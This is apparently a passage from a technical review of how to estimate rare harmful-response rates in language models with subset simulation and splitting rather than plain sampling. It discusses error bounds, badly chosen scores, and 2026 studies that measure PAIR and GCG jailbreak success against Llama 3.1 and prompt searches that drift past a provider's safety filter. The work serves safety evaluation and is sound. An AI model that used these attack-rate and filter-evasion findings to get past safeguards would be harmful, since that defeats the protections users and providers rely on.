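This is an upper bound only if the g's are right, and the usual formula for g treats different chains as unrelated. The bound can fail badly when they are related. If the mutator never changes anything, for example, every chain contains ten identical entries, so g is 9 and the simple sum gives a relative error of 0.47. With fixed levels, however, the estimate is just the share of violations in the first 1,000 draws, and its actual relative error is 2.0. By the last level, all 100 chains would typically descend from a single prompt, but the formula would still treat them as unrelated.

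The formula predicts the error better when the mutations work. Zuev and colleagues tested subset simulation on a problem with 1,000 random inputs and a known failure probability of 0.001, using 1,000 samples per level. Over 50 independent runs, the relative error was 0.28. The simple sum gives 0.16 when g = 0 and matches the observed 0.28 when g is about 2.9.

### The same calls spent on direct sampling

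Direct sampling with the same 3,700 calls would find 0.9 violations on average and have a relative error of 1.06. It would need about 44,000 calls to match splitting's relative error of 0.31, and about 12,000 even if the splitting run's true error were 0.59.

Subset simulation loses its advantage when violations are common. Suppose p is 0.05 and the evaluator has 1,900 calls. Subset simulation uses 1,000 for the first batch and 900 to refill the population above level 1, where half the entries are violations. With g = 3, the squared relative error is 0.009 + 0.004, so the relative error is 0.11. Direct sampling with 1,900 calls would yield 95 violations on average and has a relative error of 0.10. Subset simulation would match that only if its mutated prompts were as good as independent ones.

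Where the two methods break even depends mainly on how much it costs to produce a useful new prompt above a level:

| Assumption about the new prompts | Violation rate below which splitting needs fewer calls |
|---|---|
| Exact, independent draws from above any score | 17% |
| One mutation per entry, g = 3 after the first batch | about 2% |
| As above, but g = 3 in the first batch too, and survivors cost a call each | 0.6% |
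| Twenty mutations for each replaced prompt | 0.1% |

The first row follows from the idealised analysis by Bréhier and colleagues, ignoring the compute needed to sort the scores. The third uses Beck and Zuev's formula, which gives a slightly pessimistic estimate for the first batch. The last comes from *Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014), which studies the last-particle method with a conservative number of mutations. At GPT-5.4's harassment rate in ChatGPT traffic, 63 per 100,000 turns, that version would save only about a third of the calls. At a violation rate of one in a million, splitting needs far fewer calls than plain counting under all four assumptions.

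Direct sampling also has advantages that a count of calls doesn't include. It needs only a verdict on each response, not a severity score or a mutator. The evaluator can score the same responses for other violations, such as harassment or privacy, or rescore them later with a better judge. A splitting run uses one score from one judge to choose what to expand, so changing the judge usually requires a new run.

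Plain counting can also be much faster, because the evaluator can send all 44,000 prompts at once if the provider allows it. With splitting, the evaluator can send the first 1,000 together, but each of the three later populations needs nine mutations in sequence, for 28 rounds in total. To shorten the wait in the last-particle method, Walter runs many small populations in parallel and combines their counts. If K populations of N prompts need M replacements in total, the estimate is (1 − 1/(KN))ᴹ. In Walter's tests with 1,000 samples in total, populations of ten or more gave almost the same results as a single large one. Each population must still make its replacements in sequence, about 83 of them for ten prompts and p = 0.00024.

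Finally, the number of violations in a direct sample follows a binomial distribution, so the evaluator can calculate a valid confidence interval even from a few violations. If 95 of 1,900 prompts produce a violation, the 95% interval runs from about 4.1% to 6.1%. This interval doesn't depend on g or on any assumption about levels.

### How the cost grows as violations become rarer

When violations are ten times rarer, direct sampling needs ten times as many calls to keep the same relative error, while splitting needs one more level if each level keeps a tenth of the samples. *Multilevel Estimation of Rare Events* (Ullmann and Papaioannou, 2014) gives the number of calls for splitting as N + N(1 − p₀)(L − 1), where L is the number of populations and p₀ is the share kept at each level. For fixed N and p₀, the number of calls therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the violation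 rate.

But the error also grows, because each level adds a term to the sum. To hold the error steady, N has to rise in proportion to the number of levels, so the total number of samples grows roughly with the square of the logarithm. If the errors at different levels were perfectly correlated, N would have to rise with the square of the number of levels, and the total number of samples would grow with the cube of the logarithm. Beck and Zuev therefore put the power between 2 and 3, and report that 2 fits numerical experiments well.

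The next table shows the calls needed for a relative error of 0.3 when the program keeps the top tenth, g is 3 after the first batch, and the levels are uncorrelated.

| True violation rate | Splitting | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,520 | 11,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,810 | 111,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7,820 | 1.1 million |
| 1 in a million | 11,550 | 11.1 million |

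As the violation rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the number of calls needed rises a thousandfold for direct sampling and less than fivefold for splitting. Even with perfectly correlated levels, splitting would need about 67,000 calls at one in a million, compared with 11 million for direct sampling. However, mutations usually become harder at high levels. If g rises from one level to the next, the number of calls splitting needs will rise faster than in the table.

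### How many prompts to keep at each level

A stricter cutoff needs fewer levels but makes the estimated share at each one noisier. Zuev and colleagues find the best compromise by assuming that every level passes the same share p₀, that g is the same at every level, and that each level takes N calls.

The number of levels is m = log p / log p₀, and the total number of calls is C = mN. Substituting both into the sum gives a squared relative error of

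[(1 − p₀) / (p₀ (log p₀)²)] × [(log p)² (1 + g) / C].

Only the first bracket depends on p₀. Setting its derivative to zero gives ln p₀ = −2(1 − p₀), so the best pass rate is p₀ ≈ 0.203, whatever the violation rate or budget.

The minimum is very flat:

| Share kept at each level | Calls needed, compared with the best choice |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0 times |
| 0.05 | 1.4 times |
| 0.1 | 1.10 times |
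| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.04 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 6.5 times |

Any fraction from 0.1 to 0.3 needs at most 10% more computation than the best one, so the conventional top tenth is a reasonable choice and tuning it would gain little.

The best cutoff is more lenient if survivors keep their old scores, because each level after the first then needs only N(1 − p₀) calls. With independent replacements, the best pass rate approaches 1, and the method becomes the last-particle method, whose squared relative error is about log(1/p)/N. This is hard to achieve for language models because each replacement may take many mutations.

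### Why most runs come out too low

Even an unbiased estimate can be too low in most runs. Splitting multiplies shares together, so an unlucky run might halve the estimate and an equally lucky one might double it, which moves the average further. Many small errors add up in the logarithm of the estimate, which is often close to normally distributed. The estimate is then approximately *log-normal*, with a long tail of high values.

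For an unbiased log-normal estimate, the relative error determines how lopsided the results are:

| Relative error | Median estimate as a share of p | Runs that fall below p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 96% | 56% |
| 1 | 71% | 66% |
| 3 | 32% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 86% |

The effect hardly matters at 0.31, but at 10 a typical run gives a tenth of the true rate, and rare runs with very large estimates bring the average up to the true rate.

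Bréhier and colleagues saw this in a simulation of a particle that moves between two valleys by either of two routes. They ran their unbiased branching algorithm six million times for each of three score functions. With one score function, the average estimate was 1.3 in ten billion, but the 100 largest estimates supplied about nine-tenths of it. With a better score function, leaving out the 100 largest estimates changed the average by only about 10%.

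An evaluator who makes 20 runs of the first kind will almost certainly see none of the huge estimates. The average will then be too low, and the estimates will differ too little from one another, so the error bars will be too short. Researchers call this *apparent bias*. Bréhier and colleagues point out that nobody can tell in advance how many runs are enough. Large jumps in the running average are a warning sign, but a smooth average doesn't rule out rare large values.

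### Reporting the uncertainty

The simplest check is to repeat the whole run several times, each with a new first batch. The evaluator averages the estimates, including any zeros. Dividing the standard deviation of the estimates by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of that average, without assuming anything about g or the correlation between levels.

Suppose ten runs average 24 violations per 100,000 prompts, with a standard deviation that is 31% of the average. The standard error is then about 9.8% of the average. Because the estimates are skewed, the 95% confidence interval should be symmetric on the log scale, so we divide and multiply the average by the same factor to get its ends. For ten runs, the multiplier on the standard error is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, so the factor is about e^(2.26 × 0.098), or 1.25. The interval runs from 19 to 30 per 100,000.

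One run with populations of 10,000 would use the same 37,000 calls and be about as precise, but it would give the evaluator no independent results to compare. Even with several runs, if they all miss the same kind of failure, their estimates will be close to each other but too low.

When the budget allows only one run, the evaluator has to rely on the formula. The original run has a relative error of 0.31, so dividing and multiplying its estimate by e^(1.96 × 0.31), or 1.84, gives a rough 95% interval of 13 to 44 per 100,000. An ordinary interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations would run from about 9 to 39, and it would include negative rates if the relative error were above 0.51.

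Walter gives a log-scale interval for the last-particle method. With 100 prompts and an estimate of 24 per 100,000, the interval runs from 13 to 41 per 100,000. It assumes the replacements are effectively independent, so real mutations can make it too narrow.

A common mistake is to calculate a binomial interval from the last population alone. This interval is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the three earlier factors and treats related entries as independent. In the original run, 240 of the last population's 1,000 entries were violations, which gives a binomial interval of about 21% to 27%. Multiplying by 0.1³ gives 21 to 27 violations per 100,000. The relative error is 0.06, about a fifth of the figure from the full formula.

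Bayesian methods include all the levels. Zuev and colleagues first treat every possible value of each pᵢ as equally likely. If nᵢ of N entries pass a level, the updated distribution for pᵢ is a beta distribution with parameters nᵢ + 1 and N − nᵢ + 1. Multiplying the pᵢ together gives a distribution for p, which a single beta distribution approximates well. When making decisions, the evaluator can then average the expected harm over all plausible violation rates instead of using one estimate.

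This calculation is exact for direct sampling, given the starting assumption. After N draws with no violations, its 95% upper limit is about 3/N, the same as the rule of three. For subset simulation, Zuev and colleagues treat the mutated samples as independent, which makes the distribution too narrow. On the problem with a known probability of 0.001, one run's distribution had a relative width of 0.16, while repeated runs varied by 0.28. In a simulated earthquake on a six-storey steel frame, the two figures were 0.19 and 0.30 with 500 samples per level, and 0.10 and 0.13 with 2,000. A rough correction is to divide both nᵢ and N by 1 + g at each mutated level before updating. For example, when g is 3, 240 violations among 1,000 entries count as 60 among 250.

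## What badly chosen scores and levels do

Splitting can go wrong even if the code is correct and the mutations are invariant. If the severity score is good but the levels are badly spaced, the run dies out or uses far too many model calls, and the evaluator will usually notice. If the score leads the search away from most of the violations, the run can look normal and still give an estimate many times too low.

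### Levels too far apart or too close together

Suppose an evaluator with 1,000 prompts per population fixes the levels in advance, and one level is reached by only one prompt in 500. On average, two prompts reach that level. In 14% of runs none reach it, and the estimate is zero. In another 27% exactly one reaches it, and every later prompt descends from that one. This level alone contributes a relative error of 0.71, compared with 0.09 for a level that a tenth of prompts reach. Reducing the error to 0.09 would take about 55,000 prompts per population.

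Adding two levels in the gap removes most of the error. If about one prompt in eight passes each of the three resulting steps, and the prompts are independent, the combined relative error is 0.14 with 3,000 calls. Using the same 3,000 calls on the single wide step would give a relative error of 0.41.

Levels that are too close together waste calls. Levels that each pass 90% need about six times as many calls as levels that each pass 10%, as shown in the earlier comparison of pass rates. Adaptive levels avoid being too close together or too far apart, provided the score is fine enough to separate the top 10% from the rest.

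When a program branches conversations, the spacing of the levels also has to suit the number of copies. The rule that one copy in each group should reach the next level comes from Glasserman and colleagues, who treat the copies as a branching process, a mathematical model of how family trees grow. The table uses their approach to show the effect of breaking the rule when there are ten levels and a tenth of the copies pass each one, which gives a violation rate of one in ten billion.

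| Copies at each level | Population | Continuations from 1,000 starts | Relative error | Continuations needed for a relative error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Halves at each level | 2,000 | 3.0 | 204,000 |
| 10 | Stays level | 10,000 | 0.3 | 10,000 |
| 20 | Doubles at each level | 1.02 million | 0.13 | 204,000 |

With five copies, at least four runs in five end without a violation, and the squared error grows exponentially as violations become rarer. With twenty, the estimate is precise, but the program uses most of its calls on near-duplicates, and the computation grows exponentially instead. Both grow slowly only with ten copies. Glasserman and colleagues prove that splitting is then asymptotically efficient, meaning that variance multiplied by computation falls at the fastest possible exponential rate.

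Smaller mistakes in the number of copies also made the estimate less reliable in a test on a network of queues, where the true probability was known to be 5.4 × 10⁻³⁰. With the right number of copies, the estimate had a stated error of 12%. With 38% too many, the stated error was 258%. With 24% too few, the estimate was a quarter of the true value and the stated error was 57%, so the error bars did not include the true value.

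These proofs assume that a process can cross each level in only a limited number of ways, which is not true of conversations. For more general processes, *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) shows that the levels have to follow the most likely path to the rare event. Even then, splitting often falls short of the best possible efficiency.

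### The ideal score

The ideal score for an unfinished conversation is the probability that it will end in a violation, given everything said so far. If two conversations have the same ideal score, it makes little difference which one the program copies. L'Ecuyer and colleagues cite a closely related rule that conversations which have just crossed a level should all have the same chance of reaching the next. With adaptive levels, a judge only needs to put conversations in the right order, even if it gets the probabilities wrong.

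Nobody can compute the ideal score for a language model, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains. The ideal score of a partial response is the average of its scores after each possible next token, weighted by the token's probability. Each of those scores is another such average, and so on to the end of the response. Even GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses. Before the first token, the ideal score is also the probability the evaluator wants to estimate. Training a second model to predict the score is hard too, because only one in every 1/p ordinary responses contains a violation.

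The nearest equivalent for finished prompts would rank them by how easily further mutations lead to a violation. This ranking would depend on the mutator as well as the target model.

In practice, every score is a guess, and a reasonable guess can fail badly. Glasserman and colleagues estimated the chance that the second of two queues in a row would reach 100 customers before both queues emptied. They used the length of the second queue as the score. This worked when the second queue was the bottleneck, but when the first was, the estimate was 40 times too low. The second queue usually becomes that long only after a long first queue has built up and drained into it, but the program copied runs in which the first queue was nearly empty. A judge that scores only the latest reply could cause the same error in conversations where the earlier turns matter most.

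### Two kinds of violation

Suppose a target model has two kinds of violation. *Gradual* violations have a total probability of 0.00001, and the search can approach them through prompts with steadily rising scores. *Sudden* violations have a total probability of 0.0001, but prompts slightly different from the ones that cause them produce responses that look harmless. The true violation rate is the sum of the two probabilities, 0.00011.

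An evaluator runs subset simulation with 1,000 prompts per population and small mutations. The first cut discards the harmless-looking prompts from which a mutation might reach a sudden violation, so the program can find such a violation only if the first batch contains one.

| Sudden violations in the first batch | Share of runs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | about 0.00001 |
| One | 9.0% | about 0.001 |
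| Two or more | 0.5% | about 0.002 or more |

A sudden violation in the first batch has the top score, so it survives every cut. The program rejects nearly all of its mutations and enters the original again each time. One entry becomes ten copies above level 1 and a hundred above level 2. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

The average over all runs is correct, apart from the small bias that adaptive levels can add. But nine runs in ten give less than a tenth of the true rate, and nearly all the others give about nine times the true rate or more. With g = 3, the usual formula gives a typical run a relative error of 0.39, but the actual error is about 2.9.

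Even with ten runs, there is a 37% chance that all of them miss the sudden violations. Their estimates would then cluster around 0.00001, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.000008 to 0.000013, while the true rate is more than eight times the interval's upper end. Agreement between the runs shows only that they all measured the gradual violations well.

The ten runs use about 46,000 model calls, but only the 10,000 draws in the first batches have a real chance of finding a sudden violation. Direct sampling with 46,000 calls would find five violations on average and would find none less than 1% of the time.

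This is the *apparent bias* that Bréhier and colleagues saw in their particle with two routes between valleys. Closeness to the target valley, a natural choice of score, did badly there, while the particle's distance from its starting point worked much better. At a still lower temperature, where crossings were rarer, the confidence intervals from their three scores did not overlap even after six million runs.

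### Breitung's counterexamples

Engineers have argued about this problem for years. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives simple two-dimensional examples in which subset simulation moves the search in the wrong direction.

One of them has two independent standard normal inputs, u₁ and u₂. The system fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5. The first kind of failure is about 110 times as likely as the second. The performance function measures the distance left to failure, and it is the smaller of two numbers:

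- for u₁, 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ after that;
- for u₂, 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ after that.

The distance therefore falls quickly at first as u₂ rises, then slowly. As u₁ rises, it falls slowly at first, then quickly. About 2.3% of all samples are within 0.3 of failure because u₂ exceeds 2, and only 0.011% because u₁ exceeds 3.7. The first group is about 200 times larger, so the program mostly copies samples with a high u₂. But only one in 79,000 samples in that group has a u₂ above 5, whereas 29% of the second group has a u₁ above 4.

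The score causes this trouble. The same failures would be easy to find if the two distances were 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂, because at every level most samples would be on the way to the likelier failure. Breitung stresses that many scores can describe one failure region and that the choice of score can change the answer.

In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran the standard algorithm on this example 100 times with 500 samples per level. In 77 runs it missed the main failure region and gave an estimate far too low. In the other 23 it tended to overestimate. The estimates averaged 0.000024, not far from the true 0.000032, but hardly any single run came close to the true value.

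Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The average estimate was within about 1% of the reference value, but most estimates were far below it. On this problem, subset simulation was slightly worse than direct sampling. Its relative error was 2.9 with about 4,500 evaluations per run, and direct sampling would have had a relative error of about 2.6 with the same number.

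The method's defenders accept the example and have proposed repairs. Larger populations and larger mutations both help, but Kinnear and DiazDelaO concede that a user who can't see inside the system doesn't know how large to make them. Their version looks for separate groups of samples during the run and continues the search in each group independently. Kanjilal and Bect divide the inputs into bins by direction and give each bin its own levels, so that no bin empties early. Two well-chosen bins reduced the relative error from 2.9 to 1.3, though the average estimate was 13% too high. When the line between the bins was badly placed, the error stayed at about 3.

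Another of Breitung's examples is a system with four equally likely failure regions. Only nine of 50 runs found all four, so he expected the estimates to be too low. Kanjilal and Bect tested a similar function and found no such underestimate. When the regions are equally likely, the surviving regions make up for the lost ones in the estimate. A run can therefore miss whole kinds of failure and still estimate the total failure probability roughly correctly. When the inputs were divided into bins, the runs found all the regions, but their estimates of the total were less precise.

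Breitung also objects, more broadly, that users cannot tell from the output when they need a repair. They can always increase the number of samples, but without knowing when to stop they may end up doing direct sampling. He recommends subset simulation only where another method can confirm the result. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a user guide for a reliability software package, repeats the warning and advises users to draw on what they know about the system's behaviour.

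I think Breitung is right about single runs on an unfamiliar system, and few systems are less familiar than a language model. The repairs are also harder to apply to prompts. Eshra and colleagues' generator uses 200 random numbers, so dividing their space by the sign of each number would give 2²⁰⁰ bins. Dividing prompts by topic is more practical. The evaluator can run a separate search for each topic, multiply each estimate by the topic's share of the reference distribution and add the results. If all the sudden violations in the earlier example belonged to a topic that makes up 1% of prompts, their rate within that topic would be 1%, and a first batch of 1,000 prompts on that topic would contain about ten. This works only if the evaluator thinks to search that topic separately.

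### Where judges mislead the search

A judge can identify violations accurately and still rank the near misses badly. Some judges give a low score to any response that contains refusal wording. The top tenth may then consist mostly of responses to innocent prompts, which the target model had no reason to refuse. A judge that scores sensitive topics higher may rank a factual answer about the history of chemical weapons above a polite reply that is one step away from revealing someone's address.

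Partial compliance is harder to interpret. Suppose one prompt always gets a vague, mildly improper answer that scores 6 out of 10, while another gets a refusal 99 times in 100 and a full violation once. The second prompt is the dangerous one, but on most tries it scores 0 and the program discards it.

Some violations have no partial stage. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose combination of tool calls deletes important data, which a judge would naturally score only as yes or no. They also tested Dorman and colleagues' method, which uses a score to guide small changes to responses, on events whose probabilities they had verified independently. It found no events when the probability was below about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues say this is because isolated groups of responses are hard to reach through small changes.

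An evaluator can test a score in a small trial before relying on it. They take prompts from several score bands, mutate each one many times, and count how often the results reach a much higher band. If mutations of prompts that scored 6 get there no more often than mutations of prompts that scored 2, the levels between those scores use calls without bringing the search closer to a violation.

### Checks on a finished run

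With an unbiased method, an evaluator can check for a misleading score or faulty code by repeating the runs with a second judge ranking the near misses, while keeping the definition of a violation unchanged. If the average estimates from the two scores differ by more than chance would explain, at least one score is missing some violations or the code is faulty. The higher average usually deserves more attention, because an unbiased estimate rarely lands far above the true rate but can easily land far below it. The check fails if both scores miss the same violations, which is likely if both judges are language models with similar instructions.

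**Ancestors.** The program can record which first-batch prompt each final violation descends from. If 240 violations all descend from one prompt, they are closer to one observation than to 240. Bréhier and colleagues similarly sorted their successful particles by the route they took. If the most common route differs from run to run, each run is probably sampling only part of the failure region. But checking ancestry can't detect a kind of violation that no run has found. In the two-kinds example, the violations in a typical run could descend from many different first-batch prompts and still all be gradual.

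**Known failures.** Evaluators often have violations from earlier red-teaming that they can use as test cases. They can mutate each violation step by step towards ordinary prompts and watch the scores. If the score drops to zero after one small change, the search is unlikely to find that kind of violation by climbing. Evaluators have to leave these test runs out of the estimate because the starting points didn't come from the reference distribution. The runs reveal blind spots only for failures already found, and they don't show how common those failures are.

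An evaluator can check the search at an easier threshold by sampling 10,000 fresh prompts and counting the responses that reach a level one prompt in 100 should pass. About 100 should reach it, enough to expose a mutator that distorts the mix or a program that records the wrong shares. Agreement at that level is only weak evidence that the estimate at the final threshold is right. In Breitung's example, both methods would put about 2.3% of samples within 0.3 of failure, even in runs whose final estimate is 100 times too low.

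Engineers also look for a sharp bend in the curve of probability against severity, which can show that a new kind of failure now dominates. Breitung doubts that the curve would reveal the problem in his other examples. In the two-kinds example, it would bend only in runs that had already found a sudden violation.

The first batches give an upper bound on the total violation rate that doesn't depend on the score. If ten runs drew 10,000 independent prompts in total in their first batches and none produced a violation, the rate is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. An evaluator whose splitting estimate is 0.00001 should report both numbers, because the estimate covers only violations that the score can lead to, while the bound is 30 times higher but covers every kind.

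## What tests on language-model prompts have found

Three studies from 2026 apply splitting to language models. Eshra and colleagues use valid mutations, but they look for overly long and repetitive responses rather than harmful ones. Wang and colleagues study jailbreaks, but these are common among the attacks they test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion for single tokens in very small models.

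### Turning random numbers into prompts

RARETRAP, a method from Eshra and colleagues, turns random numbers into prompts using the *embeddings* of a small open model, usually Qwen3-0.6B. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model.

Each prompt has 40 positions and starts as a list z of 200 independent standard normal numbers. For position ℓ, the program computes the point

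e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) × Q × R_ℓ × z

and picks the token whose embedding lies closest to it. Here μ is the average embedding, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes the directions in which the embeddings vary. Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space, and R_ℓ is a rotation that belongs to that position. The program draws Q and the rotations at random once and then keeps them fixed, so the same z always gives the same prompt. Rotating independent standard normal numbers doesn't change their distribution, so a token is equally likely to appear at any position.

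The target model receives only the finished text, so the method also works with closed models. The program first sends 200 prompts. If at least 20 produce a violation, it reports the share that did and stops. Otherwise it extends the batch to 1,000 and runs subset simulation with the component-wise mutations described earlier, adjusting their size between levels so that about 30% succeed.

The prompts are unreadable strings that mix characters from several scripts. Models often respond that the text makes no sense and that they should ask for clarification, then keep writing. In one case, a DeepSeek model wrote that it was confused and should stop, then continued for about 18,000 more tokens until it hit the length limit. The violation rate therefore describes how a model handles gibberish, which few users send.

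### Estimates for twelve models

Eshra and colleagues made 40 estimates for ten open-weight models, covering both behaviours and two sources of embeddings for each model. The table shows the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens for eight of the models.

| Target model | Prompts from the model's own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
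| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Most of these events are not rare. The first 200 prompts were enough to settle 16 of the 40 estimates. Splitting needs fewer calls than direct sampling only below a rate of roughly 2%, and only 15 of the estimates are that low. Two of those are below 0.1%.

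Changing the embeddings can change the estimate far more than sampling error would. The paper puts the change at up to two orders of magnitude, and the largest ratio in its tables is 59, for Nemotron Nano. Replacing the program's map from numbers to embeddings with a simpler random projection cut Nemotron Nano's median response from the 20,003-token limit to 592 tokens. Prompt length had a smaller effect. For Qwen3-14B, prompts of 20, 40 and 80 tokens gave estimates of 1.0%, 0.39% and 0.09%.

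Each model in the left-hand column received different prompts, so only the right-hand column can be used to rank the models, and only for that generator. The researchers tested two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on prompts from two shared generators. Qwen3.8-27B was 55 times as likely as Nemotron to produce over-long responses with one generator and 13 times as likely with the other. Nemotron was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to repeat itself with the first generator and 7 times as likely with the second. In these two comparisons, changing the generator changed the size of the gap but not which model failed more often.

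For the two frontier models, the researchers measured only response length:

| Model and reasoning effort | Threshold in tokens | Estimate | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 0.000233 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 0.000335 | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 0.0131 | 1,900 |

The levels from these runs can be used to compare high and medium effort, although the final estimates can't. At high effort, Sonnet's third level was 8,118 tokens, so about one prompt in 1,000 produced a response at least that long. Responses of 6,000 tokens or more were therefore at least four times as common at high effort as at medium.

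The estimates cover the whole service, including parts that users don't see. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning used all the tokens, so the user would have received no text. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the generated prompts sent to Sonnet. By the fourth level the blocked share had fallen to about 30%, because the search had moved towards prompts that pass the filter. A change to the filter could therefore change the estimate even if the model stayed the same.

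### How well RARETRAP's estimates hold up

Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling in four settings, two for each behaviour, running their method five times in each setting. The average of the five runs fell inside direct sampling's 95% confidence interval in all four settings, as did most of the individual runs. This is good evidence that the mutations and the code work at rates that direct sampling can measure. The researchers claim accuracy only in that range and say that much smaller probabilities remain unvalidated.

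Most published estimates come from single runs, and some conflict. Raising the threshold can't make a violation more likely, but the estimate for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.39% to 0.76% when the threshold went from 20,000 to 32,768 tokens. For Nemotron Nano, it rose from 0.93% to 1.5% when the threshold went to 100,000. With g = 3, the usual formula gives these estimates relative errors of about 0.2, so two increases of this size are surprising. Single runs may vary more than the formula predicts. Or the researchers may have drawn a new random map for the higher thresholds, which would have changed the reference distribution.

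Ties are a further weakness, which the researchers acknowledge but do not correct. Two different lists of numbers can produce the same prompt, and different prompts can draw responses of the same length. In one run on Qwen3-14B with 100 random numbers instead of 200, the program set two levels in a row at 275 tokens. Every response that passed the first also passed the second, so the true share was 1, but the standard formula would record 0.1 and make the estimate ten times too low. In the matching run for repetition, the level failed to rise twice, which would make the estimate a hundred times too low. The researchers leave both estimates blank, but ties too small to keep a level from rising could still have affected the published ones.

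Response length is also an unusually helpful score, because near misses lead to violations. A response that has passed a few hundred tokens has often started to loop, and it then tends to continue to whatever limit applies. When Qwen3-14B received prompts from its own embeddings, the second level was only 645 tokens, and a third of the responses longer than that ran past 20,000. A search for harmful responses may not have a score that works this well.

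### A score learned from the judge

Wang and colleagues try to find a good score with SCARCE, which learns one from labelled examples of failures and normal results instead of using a hand-written score.

The researchers first tested subset simulation with learned scores on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Small random changes to an image sometimes make a classifier misread it. They made a million random changes to each of 100 images and found an average failure rate of 0.403%. Subset simulation with the five best learned scores gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a conventional version gave 0.964%. The average error per image was 400 to 500 times smaller with the learned scores than with the conventional version.

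The improvement came from a better score. The test doesn't show that splitting saves many queries, because the learned-score runs used between 660,000 and 715,000 queries per image. At a failure rate of 0.4%, direct sampling with that many queries would have a relative error of about 2%.

The jailbreak tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the target, with attacks from 20-turn runs of PAIR. Llama Guard 3 8B judged the responses, and a response counted as a jailbreak if the judge gave more than 80% probability to "unsafe".

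To compute the score, the program averages the judge's last hidden layer over the response, which gives 4,096 numbers. A small trained network then compresses these to 64. The score is the response's position along the first principal component, the direction in which those 64 numbers vary most.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean a jailbreak, so the method needs a correction. Let A be the event that a response scores above some threshold, and T the event that it is a true jailbreak. *Precision* is the share of responses above the threshold that are jailbreaks, and *recall* is the share of jailbreaks that are above the threshold. P(A) × precision and P(T) × recall both equal the probability that A and T happen together, so

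P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall.

Splitting estimates P(A), and the labelled responses give precision and recall. The last step multiplies the result by η, the assumed share of users who are attackers.

The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference rates, averaged over five attack turns and values of η from 0.001 to 0.1. The reference rates come from a finite set of attacks and are uncertain by about ±27.9%, so the test can't show that the method is accurate to 2.6%. If the correction and the reference rates used the same labels, the estimates and the reference rates would share sampling errors and agree closely for that reason alone.

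The choice of score made a large difference. The best score in the digit test was off by a factor of about 40 here. A logistic regression trained on the jailbreak labels ranked best on a standard measure of separation but had an average error of 115%. Wang and colleagues propose choosing the score by a different measure, which penalises scores when harmless responses cross the threshold. This measure ranked six families of scores in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but with only six families, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0 to 1.

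### Whether the jailbreaks were rare

PAIR succeeded on about 5% to 25% of attempts, depending on the turn. Jailbreaks become rare only when the researchers multiply these rates by η, which at 0.001 gives about 5 to 25 jailbreaks per 100,000 prompts.

Wang and colleagues say that direct sampling would need one to ten million prompts to measure such a rate with a relative error of 10%, which is true if the evaluator samples from all users. Under the model's assumption that ordinary users contribute almost nothing to the rate, the evaluator can instead sample only attacks and multiply their success rate by η. A 10% relative error then takes 1,900 attacks at a success rate of 5% and 300 at a rate of 25%. Splitting isn't needed at those rates, and it can't reduce the uncertainty in η.

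The correction creates a second difficulty, because it requires labelled jailbreaks from the distribution the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose the evaluator labels 1,000 attack responses and finds 100 jailbreaks. Thirty responses score above the threshold, and 25 of those are jailbreaks. Precision is 25/30 and recall is 25/100, so the correction factor is

(25/30) / (25/100) = 100/30.

The 25 cancels, leaving a factor of 100/30. If splitting correctly estimates P(A) as about 30 in 1,000, multiplying by this factor gives 100 in 1,000, the share of jailbreaks the evaluator had already counted. The factor is also imprecise when there are few labelled jailbreaks. The best-performing version sets the threshold so that only about a quarter of jailbreaks pass it. Even if every response above that threshold were a jailbreak, a factor based on 100 labelled jailbreaks would have a relative error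 of about 17%.

A correction calculated from one kind of attack may not work for another. The researchers tested this with GCG-style attacks, which succeeded 7.6% of the time. With the correction from PAIR, the estimate was 42% too low. After they recalculated precision and recall from labelled GCG responses, it was 2.9% too high. The score itself carried over to the new attack, but an evaluator would still need to find and label new jailbreaks before using it.

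Small leaks from ordinary users can also ruin the estimate when η is small. According to Wang and colleagues, the relative error from harmless responses that cross the threshold is

((1 − η)/η) × (P_benign/P_attack),

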